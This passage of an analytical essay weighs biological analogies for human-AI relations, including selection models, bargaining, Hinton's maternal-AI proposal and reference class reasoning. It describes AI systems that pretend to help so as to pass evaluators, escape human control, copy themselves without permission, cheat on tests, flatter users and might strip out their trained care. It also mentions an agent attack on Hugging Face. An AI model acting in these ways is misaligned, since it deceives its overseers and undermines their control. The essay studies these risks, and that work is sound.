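Lo and Zhao's most important finding is that selection can preserve some alignment while the human population dies out. They assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects grow without limit and a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, more than half of all activity must be aligned for humans to survive alongside AI that can grow without them.

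In the numerical case above, selection never favours more than 20 per cent aligned activity. At that share, humans would benefit overall only if each unit of aligned activity did over four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm. AI systems could keep providing real services, such as medical advice, while the rest of what they did made human life steadily harder.

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the chance timing of AI failures can decide the outcome. They ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of them, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, AI had five failures during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where humans declined towards extinction. The early failures held AI back while the human population and its capacity to help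 AI systems were still growing.

Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations, assuming that AI could not repair itself. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4 per cent of them, but in 99.7 per cent when they made four of the ranges more favourable at once. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not estimates of humanity's chances.

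The formula also assumes an unusual failure that destroys every copy nobody restores. After an ordinary outage, a company restarts its system from a backup because it wants the income. If it does so whether or not the system benefits people in general, s is about one half and selection does not favour any alignment. Customers may select for alignment better than this by abandoning products that harm them, but they will often fail to notice harm to others.

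The model also assumes that copies in the same lineage choose independently whether to help, so a lineage can mix the two behaviours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more coordinated than this. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all copies act alike. In the numerical case, a fully aligned lineage then loses its advantage once self-repair exceeds about 0.6 per cent of human capacity. With independent copies, selection stops favouring any help at 20 per cent.

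Ordinary rewards are a more promising source of protection than rescue after disasters. Companies already give more chips and money to systems they find useful. When Lo and Zhao added a reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal output, the share of combinations with enough alignment rose from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent.

### Punishment and governance

People can also penalise AI systems that do not help, as soybeans penalise unproductive nodules. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that do not disguise their behaviour. Under these assumptions, real help spreads best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth.

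A smaller penalty is worth accepting, but a larger one favours pretence, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake while pretenders always pass. Better evaluation would widen the range of useful penalties. Without it, harsher penalties could make AI less helpful while making it look more helpful.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, also concludes that too little and too much control can both fail. His simulations track human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance. It was only 0.320 without governance, when AI came to dominate, and 0.352 with excessive governance, which prevented domination but also most of the benefits of AI.

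Of the 1,225 starting points in a grid, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state with few benefits for either side. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. A different grid would give different percentages, and Chakraborty presents the simulations as illustrations rather than measurements.

Chakraborty's equations assume that humans and AI benefit each other, whereas Lo and Zhao ask why an AI system that helps would outcompete one that does not. Chakraborty also proves that, under a certain condition, every starting point leads to the same coexistence. His simulations end in three different states, so they evidently do not meet that condition. His work is stronger evidence that mutualism can depend on early governance than that governance will produce mutualism.

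### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

Working horses are an example of a mutualism that ended. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of horses and mules fell by almost nine-tenths. Feeding them had taken roughly a quarter of American cropland, so it was expensive to keep horses whose work was no longer worth the price of their feed. Owners sold many for slaughter and bred fewer.

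The number of horses in the United States later recovered to roughly 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding them. Affection can therefore protect some members of a species after its usefulness ends, but the country still has only about a quarter as many horses as when people needed them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the general argument in terms of bargaining. Suppose AI systems do not care about people at all. They will leave people as well off as they were before AI only if

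x < (1 − θ) + γ,

where x is the share of all resources that people need for this, θ is the fraction of its output that AI could still produce without human cooperation, and γ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of AI's full output. If people need a quarter of all resources and AI can produce 90 per cent of its output without them, their cooperation is worth only 0.1. They would have to be able to destroy another 15 per cent of AI's output to make up the difference.

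This condition does not include AI's capability, so a far more capable AI would still have to pay people if it needed them as much. Mohseni therefore recommends measuring how much of AI's supply of labour, chips and power still requires humans, as well as how capable the systems are. He assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

Being needed also gives a group less bargaining power when others can supply the same thing. If AI could buy an essential input from several identical groups of people, the groups would undercut one another until each gained little or nothing from the deal. The only company able to make an essential chip would have bargaining power, but other people would benefit only if it shared its gains.

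Some very unequal partnerships last. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived inside larger cells for more than a billion years. But Mohseni notes that a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to perform their remaining essential function. Partnerships with domestic animals often last because people control the animals' reproduction, and few people would want to be controlled that way.

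The AI researcher Katja Grace's 2023 essay *We don't trade with ants* disputes the argument that advanced AI will not bother to trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or keeping other insects off crops, and people would happily pay them to stay out of the kitchen. Grace argues that people do not hire ants because they cannot explain the job or agree on a price. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they do not face this barrier to trade.

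The greater honeyguide, an African bird, supports her point. It leads people to wild bees' nests and eats the wax after they have taken the honey. In northern Mozambique, honey-hunters attract the birds with a special call. In a 2016 experiment, this call raised the chance that a bird would guide them from about 33 to 66 per cent. A simple signal can evidently make trade possible between humans and a much less intelligent animal. But the partnership has declined in some places where people can buy sugar.

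Communication therefore removes one obstacle to trade without making people's work valuable. Some economists reply that people could still trade through *comparative advantage*, by doing the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Mohseni accepts that this could give human work some value, but comparative advantage does not guarantee the necessary condition that this value exceed the cost of the resources people need. A builder who could talk to the ants on a building site might pay them to move, but he would probably still build there.

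Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied a similar argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as staff and customers. This has given both some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over these roles, those reasons weaken, even if no AI system rebels. People's economic and political losses can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need staff may use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

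Countries rich in oil offer a partial test. A government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, because it was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. Its history is a reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI reduces governments' need for people. However, Norway's government still needed people to staff its offices, courts and police, and an automated government might not.

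### Hinton's tiger cub and mother

In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Hinton compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub. The cub is charming and easy to handle, but it will soon be strong enough to kill its owner. The owner can either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill. Hinton thought people would not get rid of AI because it was too useful, which left only the second option.

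The following month, at a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed a model for that option. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. In his account, evolution made this possible by making the baby's crying hard to bear and giving the mother hormonal rewards for looking after the baby.

He developed the idea in a 2026 talk in Toronto, which BetaKit reported. He wanted developers to stop treating a future superintelligence as an executive assistant and to train it to care more about people than about itself. He wrote on one slide that such an AI would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He also thought only caring AI systems could protect people from rogue ones. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

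The tiger cub comparison shows that something tame while it is weak may become dangerous once the balance of power changes. A much stronger party can still be safe if it has the right motives, as the comparison with a mother shows. But that comparison doesn't make such motives likely in an AI system, since nobody has built one through the process that produced maternal care.

"Control" is also too strong a word for what babies do. A crying baby can get its mother to feed it, but it cannot choose where the family lives or overrule her about medicine. The comparison supports the hope that people would survive under a more intelligent AI much more than the hope that they would remain in charge.

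### Why parents care for their young

Hamilton's rule, rB > C, explains how parental care can evolve. A mother and her child have a relatedness r of ½. If nursing raises a baby's chance of reaching adulthood by 40 percentage points, and an adult has two surviving offspring on average, the benefit B is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 offspring, and rB is 0.4. Selection then favours nursing if C, the reduction in the mother's future surviving offspring, is less than 0.4. With an unrelated baby, r is 0, so selection favours no sacrifice.

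The same rule sets limits on care. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. A child therefore benefits genetically from taking more than its mother benefits from giving. Some invented figures for nursing show the conflict:

| Age of child | Gain in the child's survival | Cost in surviving siblings | Selection on the mother favours | Selection on the child favours |
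|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.40 | 0.10 | Nursing | Nursing |
| Third year | 0.10 | 0.15 | Stopping | Nursing |
| Fifth year | 0.02 | 0.15 | Stopping | Stopping |

The mother's genes benefit as long as the gain exceeds the cost, while the child's genes benefit as long as the gain exceeds half the cost (0.075 in the third year). This *parent-offspring conflict* helps explain why young mammals resist weaning.

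Some mothers abandon their young. Giant pandas often have twins, but in the wild a mother usually raises only one and lets the other die. Mammals as a group are therefore poor evidence for unconditional maternal love. Hinton's proposal needs an AI that would keep caring for people even when this took resources that something else could use better.

### What could take the place of relatedness

Kin selection gives AI no reason to care for people, but the caring mechanism that evolved in parents can work without shared genes. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick, partly because the chick's rapid begging calls sound like a whole brood of hungry warblers. People adopt unrelated children and love them.

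Training could therefore take the place of kin selection. Developers could reward a system for attending to people's needs, much as breeders have produced dogs that are gentle with children. But this might fail in the way a warbler's parental care does when a cuckoo exploits it. The warbler responds to a colour and a sound that normally come from its own chicks, and it keeps responding to them even as a cuckoo replaces those chicks. An AI trained to respond to signs of human happiness might likewise pursue those signs at people's expense.

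Lo and Zhao find a different substitute. When people reward helpful copies in normal times, selection favours full alignment if

rB ≥ c.

This looks like Hamilton's rule, but r = 2s − 1, a measure of how accurately people direct their rewards, replaces relatedness. B is the reward and c is what a copy gives up by helping, both as fractions of its normal output. With 90 per cent accuracy, r is 0.8, so a reward of 20 per cent is worth 0.16, which is more than a loss of 0.10. With 60 per cent accuracy, r is 0.2 and the same reward is worth 0.04, which is less than the loss. This arrangement resembles the plant's treatment of its bacteria more than a mother's treatment of her child, because it lasts only while people have something to give.

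Later competition could also favour selfish AI systems over those that developers had trained to care about people. Mohseni considers AI systems that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Caring systems leave some resources to people, so selfish ones spread faster unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring ones leave. For example, if caring systems leave people 20 per cent, catching half of the selfish ones and taking 40 per cent of their resources would remove the selfish systems' advantage.

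This partly supports Hinton's hope that caring AI systems would protect people from the others. In Mohseni's model, caring systems could police selfish ones, with an expected penalty of 50 per cent when nearly all systems are caring. Selfish systems would then die out if they started below 60 per cent of the population and take over if they started above it. Caring systems could therefore protect people if they were common enough and actively policed the rest, but a single caring AI that only shared its own resources would not be enough.

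### Whether anyone could build a maternal AI

One objection to Hinton's proposal is that there may be no single maternal instinct for developers to copy, because maternal care is partly learned and also depends on hormones and circumstances. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first, but many start to care for them after about a week with them. Hormones make new mothers respond at once. In the 1960s, rhesus monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow had raised without mothers often ignored or attacked their first infants. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that a human mother's commitment also depends on her circumstances, such as how much help she can expect.

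This objection is weaker than it first seems because AI systems, though they have no hormones, do learn. A disposition that animals acquire partly through experience may therefore be easier to produce in AI than one that depends entirely on evolved circuits. A harder problem is that care can fail when something is missing from the learner's upbringing, as it did in the monkeys, and developers do not know which parts of an upbringing an AI system would need.

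A more serious objection is that nobody knows how to instil such care reliably. Hinton conceded this in Las Vegas and urged researchers to work on it. He argues that evolution solved the problem in mothers, so a solution must exist. That is a good reason to look for one, but a solution for animals may not carry over to AI, because evolution worked on mammals for some 200 million years and could build on the genetic relatedness between mother and offspring.

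Developers can train a chatbot to sound caring, but the same training tends to make it flatter people, whereas a good mother refuses some of what her child demands. A test of maternal care in AI would therefore have to include cases where helping people displeases them or requires the system to give up something it would otherwise pursue. Even if a system passed, it would still be uncertain how it would behave once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

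A very capable AI might also be able to remove its own maternal instinct. Hinton replies that most mothers would refuse to have theirs switched off, because they do not want their babies to die. This answer is sound if the AI already cares about people, because removing the instinct would then defeat the AI's own aims, but not if training produced only an imitation of care.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same Las Vegas conference, rejected the comparison and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton gave up the model of the obedient assistant because he does not expect people to keep a much more intelligent system submissive. Even if he is right, his comparison leaves out the agency Li wants to preserve. Mothers normally raise children to live without them, but the people in Hinton's comparison never become independent. In Mohseni's model, people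 who value being able to correct an AI need it to care enough to accept correction, and an AI that cares enough to keep them well fed may not care enough for that.

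## How to weigh rival analogies

Biological analogies are varied enough that people can find one to justify whatever fear or calm they already feel about AI. Gorillas lost control of their future to humans, a more intelligent species, and invasive species displace native ones. But dogs live off humans, and mothers protect infants who could never overpower them.

### Reference class tennis

People who argue about forecasts use the term *reference class tennis* for a dispute in which each side keeps answering with a different comparison. An optimist says that AI is a new technology, and people have adapted to many new technologies. A pessimist replies that AI is more like a new intelligent species, and points to how gorillas have fared alongside humans. The optimist then cites domestic animals, and the pessimist cites invasive ones. Each class contains real cases, so neither person has to say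 anything false, and neither has a reason to stop.

The problem of weighing rival analogies is older than AI. The Rockefeller Foundation describes the Johnson administration's 1965 debate about Vietnam as ultimately a dispute between historical analogies. Some officials wanted to fight and compared the situation to Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, thought of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and wanted to stay out.

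When a forecast relies on a reference class, the new case should be about as similar to the old cases as they are to one another. How long Christmas shopping took in earlier years is the best guide to how long it will take this year, because this year will probably differ from those years no more than they differed from each other. Similarly, a rat released on an island fits easily among earlier releases of rats on islands. AI does not fit any of the biological classes this well, because it can be copied exactly and is designed by the species it might displace, unlike gorillas, dogs or invasive mussels. The biological cases therefore cannot supply a base rate for AI, though they can still show how an outcome comes about.

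*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, recommends consulting many reference classes instead of looking for the correct one. It points out that a dozen AI researchers would suggest at least a dozen more classes. This protects well against relying on a single bad comparison, but an average depends on which comparisons are on the list. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that people would lose control at 90 per cent if AI is like humans meeting gorillas, 50 per cent if it is like an invasive species, 5 per cent if it is like dogs, and 5 per cent if it is like mothers. The average is 37.5 per cent. Adding chimpanzees and red squirrels to the list, at 90 per cent each, raises it to 55 per cent, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

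Forecasters need detailed reasoning to decide whether gorillas or dogs are the better reference class, so using a reference class doesn't remove the need for such reasoning. Some forecasters argue that even a poor reference class beats detailed reasoning about a new case, because people are so bad at it. They are right to distrust long stories about the future, but they still have to reason in detail when they choose the class.

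### Comparing the features that matter

A better method is to ask the same three questions about every analogy. Which feature produced the outcome in the biological case? Does AI have that feature now? What change would reverse the prediction? The table gives answers as of October 2026.

| Comparison | Prediction | Feature that produces the outcome | Does AI have it now? | What would reverse the prediction |
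|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | People lose control of their future | A large gap in ability, including technology and coordination | Only in some fields | AI that wants people to stay in charge |
| Evolution and contraception | AI pursues aims that nobody intended | Motives that come from rewarded behaviour, with nobody checking them | Partly, since models learn to cheat but developers can test and retrain them | Reliable ways to check and correct an AI system's aims |
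| Dogs and breeders | AI stays friendly | Human control over reproduction, used to select for friendliness | Mostly, though companies also select for profit | AI that copies itself without permission |
| Invasive and native species | People end up with a smaller role, or none | A shared niche, in which newcomers take what natives cannot replace | Slightly, through competition for chips, electricity and jobs | Secure resources for people who cannot compete with AI |
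| Working horses | People do well only while AI needs them | Dependence of the stronger side on the weaker | Yes, for electricity, chips and repairs | AI that values people for their own sake |
| Mothers and infants | AI protects people who have no power over it | A motive to care that lasts even when care is costly | Nobody has shown this | Training that produces only the appearance of care |

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply under different conditions. AI could resemble a dog while companies decide which models to copy, and an invasive species if that control later failed. People who use the dog analogy and people who use the gorilla analogy may agree about today's systems and disagree only about how long human control will last.

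AI currently depends on people, and people control its reproduction. Both facts protect people, but one change could remove both protections. A system that could obtain its own computers, keep them running and copy itself would no longer need people or be under their control. The analogies with dogs and horses therefore do not provide two independent reasons for reassurance.

Readers could dispute the answers in the fourth column. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was a failure to control what AI agents did, but people still decided which models to copy. Readers might therefore disagree about how strongly the attack counts against the comparison with dogs. But they would be disagreeing about something they could investigate, such as how easily an agent could rent a computer and install a copy of itself.

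A forecaster can also attach probabilities to the features instead of to the animals. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that people keep control over AI's reproduction, that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if they do, and that it is 50 per cent if they don't. The overall risk is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 18.5 per cent.

If better security raised the chance of keeping control to 90 per cent, the risk would fall to 9.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which of them to investigate, whereas an average over animals doesn't show how to lower the risk.

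### When several comparisons agree

When several comparisons lead to the same conclusion, how much they support it together depends on whether they are separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose someone begins with odds of 1 to 4 that AI will take control from people, which is a probability of 20 per cent. They then hear three alarming comparisons, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the comparisons are independent, the odds rise to

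(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,

or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 per cent. But if all three are versions of one argument, the odds should double only once, to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Most real cases lie somewhere between. If the second and third comparisons each add a little, and multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, the result is 42 per cent.

Readers can test whether several analogies share a premise by supposing that it is false and seeing which ones fail. If AI systems never pursue lasting aims of their own, the comparisons with humans and gorillas, Bostrom's sparrows and their owl, and a visit from more intelligent aliens all become much weaker, so the three are close to being one argument. The comparison with invasive species depends only partly on that premise, because companies could use obedient AI systems to take land, energy and jobs from other people.

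Two analogies can also be steps in the same argument. Human evolution is a reason to think that training may produce unintended aims, and the argument from gorillas needs unintended aims as a premise. Someone who treats the two as separate evidence that AI will take over counts that premise twice.

Agreement among comparisons is even weaker evidence because people can choose ones that support what they already believe. A writer who has already decided that AI is dangerous could pick three alarming comparisons from the 55 that the Institute for Law & AI lists, whether or not the danger was real, so finding three should hardly change a reader's mind. Their agreement would be more informative if someone chose the comparisons before knowing what they implied.

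### Experiments on comparisons and judgement

A comparison may influence people even when the resemblance is irrelevant. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some versions included trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others included reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Lyndon Johnson's secretary of state. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended more forceful intervention. Yet they did not rate the crisis as any more similar to that war, so they seem not to have noticed the influence.

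Later work has weakened the evidence from the best-known experiment on metaphor, in which people read about crime described as a beast or a virus. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments that added a version of the text with neither metaphor, and they found that the metaphor had no effect. People became more favourable to law enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read. A comparison can evidently sway people, but not reliably, and none of these experiments was about AI.

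Gilovich's result suggests restating a comparison without its imagery before accepting it. For example, the comparison to captive gorillas becomes "a far more capable group with different aims may take what you need", which is still a serious argument. "It will care for you because you are small and helpless" sounds much weaker when the reader isn't picturing a baby.

Studies of AI metaphors mostly describe which ones people use. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in Science in 2024 that the variety of metaphors for language models shows how deeply AI researchers disagree about them (the passage is reproduced in RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, 2024). According to a summary on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre, she wants people to use metaphors that accurately present AI as a computational simulation of particular tasks. This would discourage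 careless talk of machines that feel or understand. But researchers disagree about whether AI is only a simulation, and a metaphor that assumes it is cannot resolve that disagreement.

Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) lists newer work, including a paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) that distinguishes eight ways of describing AI as if it were human and advises writers on how to avoid them. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked members of the public for their own metaphors, because people often struggle to express their views of AI in ordinary surveys. This approach treats a metaphor as a sign of what someone already thinks. If pessimists prefer the gorilla analogy, that may be because they were already pessimistic.

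The evidence that comparisons affect policy is clearer. Early debates about nanotechnology were full of references to asbestos and genetically modified crops, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, and these influenced which dangers people discussed. In copyright lawsuits over AI image generators, the artists' side called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, while others compared them to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps no copy. The choice of comparison could decide whether training breaks the law. Which comparison is better depends partly on whether a trained model contains copies, a technical question that lawyers can investigate directly.

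### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, December 2025) looked for the source of disagreements about AI risk by using language models to analyse 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. Two models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. This yielded 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of these, 82 concerned human extinction or similar catastrophes, with 26 optimistic, 43 pessimistic and 13 neutral.

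The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, which made 1,118 pairs, and found a real disagreement in 1,072. For each of these, the models looked for the earliest premise on which the two sides conflicted. A revised version, from September 2026, has 1,943 conclusions in all and compares 7,477 pairs on existential risk. The results for existential risk were:

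| Earliest disagreement | December 2025 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 37% | 40% |
| What will happen | 27% | 26% |
| What is or was the case | 19% | 19% |
| What a term means | 17% | 4% |
| What is good or bad | 1% | 11% |

In both versions, about two-thirds of the disagreements began with causes or forecasts. This supports asking what produces the outcome in each comparison, since people who agree on that may have little left to argue about. The revised version found more disagreements about values, so the original conclusion that optimists and pessimists hardly disagree about them now looks too strong. Part of the increase may come from broadening the category to include judgements such as whether an estimate of risk justifies action.

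Guests also offered rival analogies, but their disagreements did not always start there. When two guests offered competing analogies for how AI would behave, Truong and colleagues classified this as a disagreement about causes. In another pair, the rival analogies followed from an earlier disagreement about a forecast. Yann LeCun argued against catastrophe partly by claiming that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, but his earliest disagreement with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system.

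Arguments related to biology were a fairly small part of the debate. In the revised version, five speakers argued that AI is safe because it lacks evolved drives. Four argued that a gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable, six that AI would become a successor species, and one that competitive selection would favour dangerous AI. By comparison, twelve speakers warned about superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, and ten saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Deciding whether dogs or gorillas are the better analogy would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

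Truong and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to a more general difference in how they see AI. Optimists tend to see it as something people design, while pessimists see its behaviour as emerging in ways nobody can fully predict. Comparisons with breeding and with natural selection express the same difference in biological terms.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The 1,072 disagreements in the first version come from 69 conclusions, each appearing in dozens of pairs. The guests of one podcast, about 88 per cent of them men, do not represent the public or AI researchers. Almost 96 per cent of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, which the models had to supply by assuming that the speaker was being consistent. About half of the causal premises were unstated. These gaps limit the study, but they also show why comparisons are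 hard to assess in conversation, where people often don't say which cause they have in mind.

### Should people stop using analogies?

Some critics want to replace analogies with direct study of AI. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) takes a moderate position. It argues against trusting anyone who claims that AI will certainly have some effect because it is just like something else, since nobody understands AI well enough to be certain. But it supports using metaphors as "intuition pumps" that help people think of ideas and explain them.

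Others go further and argue that broad comparisons have become obsolete. Their reasoning resembles forecasting a war's death toll. The average of past wars is a reasonable guide until a particular war is about to begin, when the size of the armies and their weapons matter far more. On this view, the comparison with evolution may have been useful in 2005, when nobody could study a capable AI system, but researchers can now train a system and see how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of this kind is better than a comparison with apes.

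Experience supports them to some extent. Early chatbots could hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of having goals. It was natural to expect them to have obvious goals, because in animals intelligent behaviour goes together with pursuing goals.

A familiar comparison can also be worse than none. In 1965 the astronaut James McDivitt tried to bring his Gemini 4 spacecraft close to its used rocket stage by pointing at it and firing his thrusters, as a driver would speed up to catch another car. This did not work, because speeding up puts a spacecraft into a higher orbit, where it takes longer to go round the Earth. Pilots had to learn how orbits work, which driving could not have taught them.

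Defenders of analogies reply, correctly, that there is no direct evidence about systems nobody has built. Critics cannot avoid this problem by studying current models, because any conclusion about a future system drawn from a current one is also an argument by analogy and has to pass the same test. Both systems may learn by gradient descent from human writing, which would strongly support the analogy. But the analogy could fail if the future system can manage without people and the current one cannot.

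Which source is closer depends on the question about AI. Direct study of AI systems is better for behaviour that already occurs and whose causes researchers can vary, such as cheating on tests, flattering users or copying files without permission. For example, the history of contraception adds almost nothing to the experiments on models that learned to cheat.

Biological and historical analogies are still useful for studying conditions that do not yet exist and that nobody could safely create, such as AI systems no longer needing people. Horses, legumes and oil states are real cases in which one side came to need the other less. In such cases the weaker side can lose its protection, though the outcome varies. Researchers can use these cases to identify a danger and the change that would cause it, but not to estimate how likely the danger is.

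Direct evidence can also go out of date. The attack on Hugging Face showed that language models can pursue goals for long periods, but someone who had studied only the chatbots of 2023 might have concluded that they do not. Results from one generation of AI need checking in the next, especially when developers have added something new, such as long-term memory or the ability to work without supervision.

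People who rely on biological comparisons could test them by recording in advance what each one implies about the next generation of models. If training works like dog breeding, selecting against deception should make models more honest even in situations that developers did not test. If it works more like natural selection, each new ability should give models new ways to earn rewards without doing what developers intended. Developers can check both predictions before a system is powerful enough for such failures to be dangerous.
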